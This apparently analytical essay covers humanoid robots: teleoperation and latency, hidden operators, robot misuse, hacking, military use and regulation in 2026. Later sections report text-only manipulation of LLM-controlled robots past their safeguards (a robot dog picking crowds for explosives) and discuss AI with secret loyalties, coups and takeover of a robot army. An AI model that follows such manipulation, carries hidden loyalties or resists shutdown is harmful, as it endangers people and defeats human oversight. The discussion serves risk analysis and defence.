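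Surviving without people is the only one of the three that clearly requires robots or a biological substitute. The case for this is strong because chips and power stations wear out. An AI with long-term goals therefore has good reason not to kill everyone until it has replaced them. If it already had secure control, however, it could have people build the replacements at whatever pace was possible. If Lee is right about the fifty years, people would remain useful to such an AI for about that long, but they wouldn't regain control as a result.

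## Robots operated from a distance

In teleoperation, a person makes the decisions and a robot does the physical work, the reverse of the workforce Cotra asked Lee to imagine, in which an AI directs human workers. Teleoperation makes robots harder to judge, because a robot with no general intelligence can appear to have it while a person is steering. It also shows what today's robot bodies can do when a human's general intelligence controls them.

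### From the operator's body to the robot's

Engineers have several ways to record an operator's movements. *TWIST* (Ze, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a motion-capture system that tracked the operator 120 times a second but wasn't portable. Other teams put the operator in an exoskeleton, a jointed frame worn on the body. According to *SPOT* (2026), virtual-reality headsets have since become the most common choice because they are accessible. *HuMiT* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a consumer headset, two hand controllers and two trackers strapped to the lower legs. The operator can put it all on in under a minute, and the headset's software estimates the position of 24 points on the body about 80 times a second.

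The robot can't simply copy those positions, because its proportions are different. Both teams used the Unitree G1, which is only 1.3 metres tall. At the start of a HuMiT session, the operator stands in a set pose while software compares each limb with the robot's. The software then scales the position of each wrist and ankle:

p(robot) = α × p(operator)

Here p is a position measured from the pelvis and α is the robot's limb length divided by the operator's. If α is 0.7 and the operator holds a hand 50 cm in front of the pelvis, the target for the robot's hand is 35 cm in front of its own pelvis. This calculation takes less than a millisecond. TWIST instead calculated a target angle for every joint, and took about 0.7 seconds to produce its targets.

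An operator can't keep the robot balanced, because its weight is distributed differently from a person's and the operator can't feel it tip, so a policy does the balancing. The policy is trained in simulation by much the same method as a dancing robot's. It receives the operator's scaled movements instead of a recorded dance, along with readings from the robot's sensors, and makes the robot follow the operator as closely as it can without falling. TWIST's policy set new joint positions 50 times a second, and controllers in the robot adjusted the motors 1,000 times a second.

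The operator also needs information back from the robot. TWIST returned neither video nor touch, so its operators struggled whenever something blocked their view, and couldn't feel whether the robot had gripped an object. Its successor, *TWIST2* (2025), gave the robot a motorised neck and showed the operator the robot's view.

Honda also aims to give operators some sense of touch. Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026) describes a stationary robot with many-fingered hands, which a staff member operated from a small control room at the Japanese technology fair. Sensors in the robot's fingertips measure force, and the operator's gloves vibrate to convey contact. Because distances are hard to judge through a camera, Honda also designed software that uses the operator's eye and hand movements to estimate which object the person wants, then corrects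 the position and angle of the robot's hand. Ubergizmo couldn't verify which of these functions were running during the demonstration. With or without them, the person still assesses the situation and decides what to do.

### How much delay a robot can tolerate

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Over a link of length d, a signal therefore needs at least

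t = 2d / 200,000 seconds

to go there and back, with d in kilometres. For a link of 10,000 kilometres, that is 0.1 seconds, or 100 milliseconds. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart over the surface, so even the longest direct cable would need only about 200 milliseconds. Real cables take detours, and network equipment adds more delay.

A tenth of a second matters a great deal for balance. A standing robot falls roughly as a pencil does when it stands on its tip. Once it has begun to tip, its lean grows as

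θ(t) = θ₀ × e^(t/T), where T = √(h/g)

Here θ₀ is the lean at the start, h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If h is 0.7 metres, which is plausible for a robot of the G1's size, T is about 0.27 seconds.

Suppose the operator is 10,000 kilometres away and tries to correct the lean personally. Human reaction time is about 200 milliseconds, the link adds 100, and HuMiT's own delay adds 65, for a total of 365 milliseconds. In that time, a lean of 3 degrees grows to nearly 12. A controller on the robot that responds within 20 milliseconds lets it grow by only 8%. TWIST's total delay was about 0.9 seconds, long enough for a lean to grow 29-fold, so its robot would have fallen before the operator's correction arrived.

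Balance therefore has to be controlled on the robot or very close to it, while goals can come from far away. An instruction to put a cup in the sink works just as well if it arrives a tenth of a second late. Hand movements fall in between, because people can cope with a delay by slowing down. When Cao and colleagues tried two systems with delays of 120 and 145 milliseconds, the operator had to pause and correct after each movement.

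The equipment often adds more delay than an ocean would. Xiong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremControl*, used released videos to estimate the delay of ten earlier humanoid systems, and got figures from 178 milliseconds to more than 700. They traced part of this to the motor controllers, which pull each joint towards its target position but ignore how fast the target is moving, so the joint trails behind. The lag is roughly

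ℓ = 2 × (1 − η) / ω

where ω measures how quickly the joint responds and η is the fraction of the target's speed that the controller takes into account. For a joint with an ω of 25 radians per second, the lag is 80 milliseconds if η is 0 and 16 if η is 0.8. With this change and a simpler mapping between the two bodies, Xiong and colleagues reduced the total delay to 54 milliseconds. Their operators could then use a G1 to juggle a ping-pong ball and return one with a paddle.

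HuMiT's robot caught a thrown ball in 2 of 10 attempts, while the two systems with longer delays caught none in 20 attempts between them. This is weak evidence that the shorter delay helped. If all three systems were equally good, there would be about a one in ten chance that HuMiT would make both catches. Even if the shorter delay did help, a 10,000-kilometre link would raise HuMiT's delay to 165 milliseconds, longer than either of the other systems' delays over a local connection.

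An LLM controlling a robot from a data centre 10,000 kilometres away faces the same 100-millisecond delay, however fast it computes. For now, that delay is the smaller part of the problem, because LLMs still take seconds to produce each command. Moving the data centre next to the robot would barely help them, though it would help a much faster model. Until LLMs are much faster, they can choose goals and hand positions, much as a distant human operator can, but a faster system has to keep the robot upright.

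### A person behind the performance

In what researchers call the "Wizard of Oz" technique, a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at the launch of the company's Cybercab, a driverless taxi. Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and that the robots would walk among them. According to Understanding AI, it seems pretty clear that people were controlling the robots remotely, because Tesla's hardware was good enough for bartending but its software wasn't.

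Serving drinks to a crowd of strangers is much better evidence of general intelligence than a backflip, because nobody can script what the guests will do. At Tesla's event, though, the intelligence was presumably that of the people operating the robots remotely.

The humanoids that danced, boxed and did backflips at IFA, Berlin's consumer electronics fair, in September 2026 are a less certain case. The Spanish news site Qué! reported that a person with a hand controller was running almost all of them (*Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan*, 2026). Larger outlets neither confirmed nor denied this. Issel's Euronews report, *Laundry, backflips and panda suits* (2026), describes robots in panda costumes doing backflips, one that was shaky after doing the splits, and another loading a washing machine very slowly, but doesn't discuss who was in control. The Rundown's *IFA’s robot runway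 shows hardware progress as autonomy faces a harder test* (2026) notes that the organisers' account of the show, which featured 11 brands, doesn't settle the question either. Qué!'s claim is plausible, but nobody seems to have checked it robot by robot.

Even if it is right, the operators in Berlin were probably doing much less than Tesla's. A hand controller has a couple of sticks and perhaps a dozen buttons, while a G1 has 29 joints, so nobody could use one to position every limb during a backflip. The operator more likely presses a button to start the routine, and a trained policy then controls the movements. "Remotely controlled" can therefore describe several quite different ways of dividing the work between operator and robot.

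| Arrangement | The person supplies | The machine supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Hand controller with stored routines | The choice of routine, the timing and perhaps the direction of walking | Balance and every joint movement |
| Headset and trackers, as in HuMiT | All the decisions and the positions of hands and feet | Balance and the joint angles |
| Honda's planned assistance | The choice of object and the approach to it | Fine corrections to the hand and its grip |
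| Remote advice, as at Waymo | Guidance when the software is uncertain | Everything else |

When an operator triggers a stored routine, a policy performs the acrobatics, so a backflip is no more evidence of general intelligence than it would be without an operator. A robot controlled through a headset can deal sensibly with things it has never encountered, because a person is doing the thinking.

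If a hidden person might be operating a robot, viewers should be more cautious about the feats that would otherwise impress them most. In the invented example of the strange kitchen, one success raised the probability that a robot was general from 1% to 34%, because a general robot succeeded half the time and a narrow one 1% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that a person is steering, and a person also succeeds half the time, a robot whose own controller is narrow will appear to succeed in 10.8% of attempts instead of 1%. One success then multiplies the odds that the robot is general by about 4.6 instead of 50, which raises the probability from 1% to just under 5%.

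### What the labels on videos tell viewers

A trustworthy label could restore most of that lost evidence. In 2017 Angelica Lim proposed in MIT Technology Review that any robot under full-time remote control should be labeled as such. She also pointed to British principles of robotics from 2010, under which users should always be able to "lift the curtain" and see how a robot works.

Makers don't generally do this. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from six robot makers on 28 October 2026. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous. One from AGIBOT was partly labelled, and five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had no label. Token Runner couldn't check the tenth, from 1X. None of the other nine disclosed that a person was steering.

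The lack of an "autonomous" label on a robot post isn't evidence that a hidden operator is controlling the robot. Unitree marked one post "Fully Autonomous" in September but put no label on the launch post for its H2-X robot, which had 14.7 million impressions. Viewers can't tell whether that difference means something or is an oversight.

The launch of 1X's home robot, NEO, in October 2025 shows how confusing partial labels can be. When the *Wall Street Journal* tested a NEO, a voice explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee said the robot was teleoperated throughout that test, but noted that 1X had labelled two scenes in its own video, answering the door and putting away dishes, as autonomous. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied that every action with an on-screen caption from the robot's AI planner was "100% autonomous". Viewers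 who knew what the captions meant could therefore tell that those actions were autonomous. 1X's post of the video on X had no label in its text and has had more than 69 million impressions.

The label "autonomous" is also vague. It could describe a robot that received no help in one chosen take, or one that rarely needs help. Figure's rule for its trials in unfamiliar homes is more informative, because an attempt ends and counts as a failure if a person has to step in for safety. A label that gave the number of attempts and interventions would be better still, because viewers would learn how reliable the robot was as well as who controlled it.

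### Does remote control show that robot bodies are good enough?

A remotely operated robot is also a kind of experiment. Its operator is a person, whom everyone accepts as generally intelligent, so whatever the robot still can't do must be due to something other than a lack of general intelligence.

People who think software is what holds robots back are encouraged by remote operation, which they take as evidence that the bodies are already adequate. Under human control, robots can fold sheets, carry boxes and get around cluttered rooms. TWIST's operators had a G1 crouch to lift a box from the floor, kick a door shut with its hands full and dance a waltz with a person. If a cheap program could control such a robot as well as a practised person can, building robots would become very profitable, and there could be billions of them within a few years.

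Sceptics reply that robot bodies must be inadequate, because companies could already hire people cheaply to control them and would do so if the bodies were good enough. Many people around the world would steer a robot for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them to do physical work this way. Like Lee, the sceptics point to the human body's durability, and they add that it uses little energy and has excellent senses.

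The sceptics' inference is good, but it doesn't show quite what they take it to show. The cost of getting one hour's worth of ordinary human work from a remotely steered robot is

C = (w + c) / s

where w is the operator's hourly wage, c is the cost of the robot per hour of operation, including repairs, and s is its speed compared with a person on the spot. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a local worker costs $15 an hour, the operator $1 and the robot $6. If the robot works at a third of human speed, C is $21 and nobody will hire it. At two-thirds of human speed, C is $10.50 and the business is viable. A robot could therefore be physically capable of every task in a job and still be too slow to be worth using.

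The same formula is evidence against blaming software alone. If a free program replaces the operator but works no faster, w drops to zero and C falls only from $21 to $18, which is still more than the local worker costs. Better software would also have to make the robot faster, or able to do things that people can't do through a headset. It might well do so, because some of the slowness comes from the delay, the poor view and the missing sense of touch. A program running on the robot would avoid the delay and could use the robot's sensors directly.

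Failures in Cao and colleagues' real-world tests had a mix of causes. One operator steered the G1 through ten attempts at each of five tasks.

| Task | Successes out of 10 | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a water jug | 9 | The jug tipped out of the robot's grasp |
| Sitting down on a chair | 7 | The chair was out of view after the robot turned round |
| Hanging up a coat | 6 | The operator couldn't control the hanger's orientation |
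| Pushing a wheeled chair | 5 | The chair was hard to steer |
| Catching a ball | 2 | The robot's arms couldn't reach where the operator's could |

With a person operating it, the robot succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts (58%). Most adults would do far better with their own bodies, so general intelligence isn't enough to make this robot dexterous. Losing sight of the chair was a problem with the operator's view, which a better camera could fix, but the short reach and at least part of the weak grip are limits of the robot's body. Performance under remote control is a lower limit on what a body can do, because a controller better suited to that body might do more.

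The case against the robots' bodies is strongest on endurance. The overheating that interrupted TWIST's sessions affects a robot whoever controls it, and even with an improved ratio of work to rest, the G1 works only between a third and 60% of the time. An operator could switch to a second robot while the first one cooled, but the employer would have to buy both. Cao and colleagues add that current hardware and the way they trained their policy rule out carrying heavy objects while walking.

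By 2026, remote operation is less rare than the sceptics assume. A Los Angeles Times story in The Spokesman-Review, *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. The purpose of his job is to produce recordings that engineers use to train a policy, so it shows that the robot can pour coffee but not that it could earn enough in a café to cover its cost.

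These recordings can be very effective training data. In *Teleopit*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on 96 successful demonstrations by operators. The policies then controlled the humanoid without a person and succeeded 90% and 95% of the time. For that narrow purpose, the missing part was software, and a small set of demonstrations was enough to produce it.

On balance, the evidence suggests that current robot bodies are good enough for many short, light tasks, for which they mainly lack software. They are not good enough for a full day of physical work, whatever controls them. The forecast of billions of robots within a few years of the right software therefore seems too optimistic, unless that software also speeds up the design of better machines.

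### Remote staff in the home

Home robots will probably introduce teleoperation to people who have never thought about it. A couple of companies have promised the first deployments by the end of 2026, and Understanding AI expects these to be quite limited and in some cases to rely heavily on remote operators. 1X says that its NEO robot works autonomously by default, but that the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through a chore it doesn't know. The owner can also steer it from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset. Token Runner reports that the chief executive of Zeroth, another robot company, considers remote operation in the home necessary for safety.

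This creates a privacy problem, because a stranger can look around the home through the robot's camera as it moves from room to room. Scheduling the visits gives the owner some control over what the operator sees, but the recordings may be kept after the visit. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that videos of NEO under remote control become training data for its AI model, so an owner who lets an operator load the dishwasher is also supplying footage of the kitchen, perhaps without much thought. A fully autonomous robot that sent its images to a cloud LLM would raise some of the same concerns.

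Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when a robot is operated remotely than when a human cleaner does the work. Suppose a robot knocks a pan of hot oil off the stove. The operator may have made a mistake, the video may have arrived late, or the balance policy may have moved an arm to prevent a fall. If the software was also correcting the operator's grasp, as Honda intends, even the operator may not know what caused the movement. To find out, the company would need to record both the operator's commands and the robot's own adjustments. Delay also limits what anyone can fairly expect of the operator. A robot moving at one metre per second travels about 37 cm in the 365 milliseconds calculated earlier, so a system on the robot has to keep it from hitting a toddler, which makes the manufacturer partly responsible for the outcome. 1X has told the *Wall Street Journal* that families with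 young children can't take part in its home testing.

Signals cross an ocean quickly enough that physical work could move abroad, as call centre work did. Someone in Manila could clean a flat in Munich without a visa, at Philippine wages, and it isn't obvious which country's rules on pay, hours and safety should apply. The operators might not keep these jobs for long, since recordings of their work help to train the AI systems that could replace them.

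A channel built for a human operator can also carry commands from anyone or anything else with access to it. HuMiT's policy is controlled by 43 numbers giving the height and velocity of the pelvis and the positions and angles of the wrists and ankles. It moves the robot the same way whether those numbers come from a person in a headset, an intruder who has broken into the connection or a robot-use agent. A company that installs such a channel so its staff can help with the laundry has therefore done most of the engineering needed to put the robot under an AI's control.

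## Human misuse of robots

An intruder could hijack the connection that lets a remote worker load someone's dishwasher by robot, and use the robot to attack its owner. Misuse like this does not require general intelligence in the robot, because a person supplies the intent and the plan. In July 2016, after a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers, the police killed him by steering a bomb-disposal robot with an explosive charge to his hiding place. A murderer could use the same machine in the same way, though few people would call what the police did misuse. The robot let the police reach the gunman without anyone walking into his line of fire. Other robots offer strength, or the endurance to watch a doorway for days. Hijacking a robot also makes the attacker harder to identify, because investigators will trace the robot to its owner first.

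### Talking a robot into harm

Developers train LLMs to refuse dangerous requests, but these refusals can fail when an LLM controls a robot. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, tested such robots with colleagues in the US and describes the results in *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026). The robots rejected openly malicious commands, such as an order to hit someone. But using only text, the researchers got a range of them to do hazardous things. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

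Jared Perlo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* that people could manipulate robot dogs and driving assistants into detonating explosives or deliberately running into pedestrians. Those people might not own the robot. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for robot safety, cite real-world trials in which outsiders got past a robot's safeguards through what its camera saw.

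These results are stronger evidence that safeguards are weak than that robots are dangerous. Finding a crowd is easy, and anyone who owns a robot dog could steer it there by hand. Manipulating the LLM mainly helps people who lack the skill to program a robot or who want to misuse someone else's. This is also the only kind of misuse in which the machine's general intelligence matters, because the LLM can do some of the planning. As LLMs get better at controlling robots, the person will need to contribute less. But an ordinary remote-controlled robot follows every command, so even an LLM that only sometimes refuses is an improvement in that respect.

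Barez wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. Those would stop an arm from swinging at someone's face. They would do much less against a robot that carries a package into a busy square, because each of its movements is harmless by itself. Barez recognises the general difficulty that the same movement can be safe or harmful, as when boiling water poured from a kettle lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

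### Breaking in

Someone who breaks into a robot doesn't have to persuade an AI to cooperate. The best-documented cases involve Unitree, probably in part because its robots are cheap and common. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (April 2025) reported that two security researchers had found an apparent back door in the company's Go1 robot dogs, through which anyone could spy on customers around the world.

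That September, researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take complete control of two models of robot dog and two humanoids, the G1 and the H1. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, one infected robot could find others within wireless range and take them over without further human help.

The G1 was vulnerable again in 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months finding a way to take over any G1 within Bluetooth range. An intruder could watch and listen through the robot, walk it out of the building, or turn off its collision detection and other safety checks. The robot weighs about 40 kilograms, enough to injure a child badly. Unitree fixed one flaw within about two months of Laflamme's report and paid him $5,000, but those in the robot's own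 software are harder to fix.

A flaw that spreads from robot to robot can turn one break-in into many. If every compromised robot took over another every ten minutes, an attack that began with one robot would reach 64 within an hour. Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room, so it isn't clear how far it would spread in a crowded warehouse.

His findings also affect how Barez's safety layers would have to be built. If a no-go zone around people runs on the robot's main computer, an intruder with full control can switch it off, so the safeguard would need separate hardware that no command to the robot can override. An attacker might also combine manipulation with a break-in. At the Chaos Computer Club's 2025 congress, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a security assessment of Unitree's robots that went from manipulating the AI to taking over a humanoid remotely.

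### Robots in war

The robots used in Russia's war on Ukraine have not needed general intelligence. Both sides have used enormous numbers of small drones that carry explosives, and by many estimates these drones have caused most of the casualties. Human pilots steer most of them by watching video from the drone's camera. Ground robots, usually on wheels or tracks, bring up supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and sometimes fire machine guns. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots.

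Legged robots have done much less. Foundation, a startup in San Francisco, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in 2026 to test them in reconnaissance and non-combat logistics. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) ("Trials in Ukraine helped improve the Phantom MK2 robot") reports that the robots had short battery life, poor protection against damp and dust, and too little strength for heavy loads. The trials also showed that a robot in the field needs tougher joints and must be able to get up after a fall. Most of these weaknesses are common to humanoid robots, and mud makes them worse.

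*These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Foundation has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers. By late October, though, the company was paying its staff late. Foundation says its new model can carry 91 kilograms. It wants a person to make the final decision to use force, but it hasn't ruled out armed versions if the US military asks for them. One company testing humanoids in Ukraine expects them on the battlefield as early as 2027 (Euronews, *Гуманоидные роботы могут выйти на поле боя уже в 2027*, 2026). Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects cost and technical limits to keep favouring simpler wheeled machines, which seems more likely for the next few years.

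Some of the most alarming evidence is fake. In February 2026, videos posted on X appeared to show squads of Unitree humanoids firing rifles on a Chinese training ground, and one post had more than 1.5 million views. Steinwehr (2026) established in *Are China's robot soldiers just AI fakes?* that the videos were AI-generated. In one, a robot walks straight through a stack of sandbags.

### The makers' pledge

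People have strapped guns to robot dogs. In October 2022, after videos of this had spread online, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter, which *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints. They promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' intended uses "when possible". They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law.

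The pledge hasn't kept Unitree's robots away from weapons. The research firm Kharon found that US Marines tested one with a rocket launcher in November 2023. Chinese state television showed others in a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. In April 2025 the Chinese army released a video of a Unitree Go2 firing an automatic rifle from its back. Shiv Nadar University's *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* describes modified Go2s in all the major army formations of China's Western Theatre Command, which faces India across the Himalayas. China's army also has purpose-built "robot wolves". eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare* (2026) reported that state media showed them carrying rifles and working as a group in a city combat drill.

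Unitree says it doesn't sell to China's military, and it isn't clear how the army got the robots. A Go2 costs less than $3,000, so anyone could buy one and fit a rifle to it. But Unitree also promised to look into its customers' plans. Kharon found that at least eight of the universities Unitree supplies hold licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in a document in December 2022, two months after Unitree's promise, that it had bought Unitree products for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may never have seen that document. Rules that China introduced in March 2025 might prevent the company from disclosing what it knows about the army's use of its robots.

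The Pentagon briefly listed Unitree as an alleged Chinese military company in 2026, according to a later Kharon report. The pledge probably limits what its signatories build and advertise, but it can't stop buyers from putting a rifle on a cheap robot that can carry one.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Soldiers who refuse an order sometimes decide who governs. In August 1991 a KGB special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

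Anyone who wanted to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers to fight and officials to administer. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this check, because leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems would need hardly anyone's consent. The AI might be openly loyal to one leader, or it might have a secret loyalty that someone built in during training. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

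Much of this argument holds without robots. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, and a lot of their work was listening, reading and keeping files. LLMs in a data centre could do that. Robots become important when a regime wants to replace the people who carry guns. Alt and colleagues think that enough military automation could cut the number of people who must agree to a coup from thousands to a few at the top.

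How capable the robots must be depends on whether the plotters are seizing power or holding it. Coups have often succeeded with a small part of an army, and a seizure may take only a day or two. Armed drones and wheeled vehicles could block roads and threaten a parliament while a few loyal people made the arrests. The machines would need to navigate and recognise targets, and current ones already do some of this, but they wouldn't need dexterity or general intelligence.

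Holding power means months of patrols, searches and arrests. Suppose a regime wants a guard on each of 1,000 street corners at all hours. If each guard works 40 hours a week, the regime needs 4,200 people. If a robot can work 40% of the time, which is within the range of the Unitree G1 on light work, the regime needs 2,500 robots, plus 125 technicians at one for every 20 robots. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the idea might appeal to a dictator, who could choose 125 people for their loyalty and pay them very well. The technicians could still refuse, however, and if all 125 did, they could disable the whole force.

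The saving disappears if a person has to steer each robot. Keeping 1,000 robots under remote control around the clock takes the same 4,200 people, although they may find it easier to obey a terrible order from an office than in front of a crowd. The argument therefore depends on robots that can patrol a city by themselves, tell a protester from a passer-by and stay upright when people push them. To search a flat or handcuff someone, they would also need much better hands than today's robots have. Robots in 2026 don't have all these abilities, at least not reliably enough to govern with.

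Governments are starting to use humanoid robots for policing, though mostly for show so far. Steinwehr notes that one has patrolled Shenzhen alongside police officers, and that others are directing traffic, or being trained to, in cities such as Wuhan and Shanghai. Chinese firms presented humanoids for riot control at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, according to OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database.

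Human refusal is not a very dependable check. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers led them in, and Xu went to prison. Robots would make repression easier for rulers who now depend on their soldiers, but rulers have often managed it without robots.

Perlo and colleagues describe a slower way for robots to concentrate power. If employers can get physical work done without workers, they have less reason to respond to workers' needs. A general strike would then put less pressure on employers, or on a government they supported.

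### What legs and hands add

Most of the violence a person could commit with a robot is already possible with a drone, a car or a gun. In 2016 one man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice. A drone flies over fences and is much faster than a robot dog. An attacker could buy 40 small drones at $500 each for the $20,000 that one G1 costs. The sceptics are right that humanoids and robot dogs add very little for someone who only wants to kill.

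Robots add more to what an attacker can do when they are already indoors. An attacker has to get a drone into a house, but a hijacked home robot is already there, and it has cameras and the owner's trust. A robot dog can also climb stairs that would stop most wheeled machines, and can wait at the top for longer than a small drone can hover.

Robot hands matter most to people who want to control others without killing them. Drones can make a street too dangerous to enter, but they can't search a cupboard, guard a prisoner or drag someone out of a building. Governments have always needed people for such work. Humanoid robots could replace those people, but only if they become much more dexterous, so this danger depends more on progress in manipulation than on the running and backflips that frighten viewers of robot videos.

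### The rules in 2026

American rules made in 2026 deal mainly with hacking. On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) generally stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and robot dogs. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before they can be sold in the US. The FCC (2026) cites a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use such robots to spy on Americans or take control of the robots remotely.

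The rule depends on where a robot is made, not on how secure it is. Models the agency has already approved can stay on sale with whatever flaws they have, and American-made robots with the same flaws are unaffected. Makers can also apply to the Department of War for an exemption. The rule doesn't restrict federal purchases, but the GUARD Act would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. The House passed it on 22 July as part of the annual defence bill, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

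A Massachusetts bill would ban the manufacture, sale and use of robots and drones that carry weapons, with exceptions for the US military and its contractors (MassRobotics). Boston Dynamics says it would be the first such law in the country. The state's House approved the bill by 155 votes to 1, and Mintz (2026) reports that it was before a Senate committee in June, with the formal session due to end on 31 July. The bill would give the makers' pledge legal force against private buyers, where the pledge is weakest.

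Manipulation is harder to legislate against. Barez thinks the law in the UK, US and EU is completely unprepared for it, and that nobody has tested whether the user, the robot's maker or the AI developer would be liable for an injury. Existing robot safety standards mostly aim to prevent forceful collisions, so they cover a robot that hits someone by accident better than one that follows a harmful instruction. Alt and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act classes most advanced robots as high-risk, which brings duties on oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, but that engineers don't yet have good ways to meet them. Perlo and colleagues add that the act overlaps confusingly with the EU's machinery rules. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, addresses break-ins by setting security requirements for most connected products. It is due to apply in full from December 2027.

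These rules would do little to stop a government from building an obedient robot force. The AI Act exempts military systems, and a UN resolution on autonomous weapons has only started discussions. The Massachusetts bill would help a little by requiring police to follow the usual warrant rules when they use robots and to report that use every quarter. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to go further and require military AI systems to obey the law and refuse to take part in a coup.

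### Misuse and loss of control

In every kind of misuse, a person intends the harm, and stopping that person usually stops the robot. When people lose control of an AI, it pursues something nobody asked for, and no owner can stop it. Fixing one of these problems can worsen the other. A perfectly obedient robot would pose no risk of escaping control, but it would be ideal for a dictator because it would carry out any order.

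Robot soldiers that refuse illegal orders would protect against a coup but reduce human control, because their commanders couldn't fully direct them. They might also refuse to defend the country if they misjudged what was legal. A reasonable compromise is to let a robot decline to act but never let it resist being switched off. A robot that refuses and then does nothing gains no power, although a determined ruler could have engineers retrain it.

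A coup could also make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to give AI systems weapons and remove the people who might have stopped them. If they had turned to AI because they didn't trust human soldiers, they could hardly use human soldiers to keep watch on it. An AI with its own goals would then have a robot army without having to build one.

Switching robots off is a problem in both cases. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes, while a permanent network connection creates security and privacy risks. A maker that could stop all its robots at once could better defend against a rogue AI or a worm, but an intruder might gain control of the same switch. A switch that could only stop the robots, not steer them, would be safer, though someone could still do a lot of harm by stopping every robot in a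 hospital.
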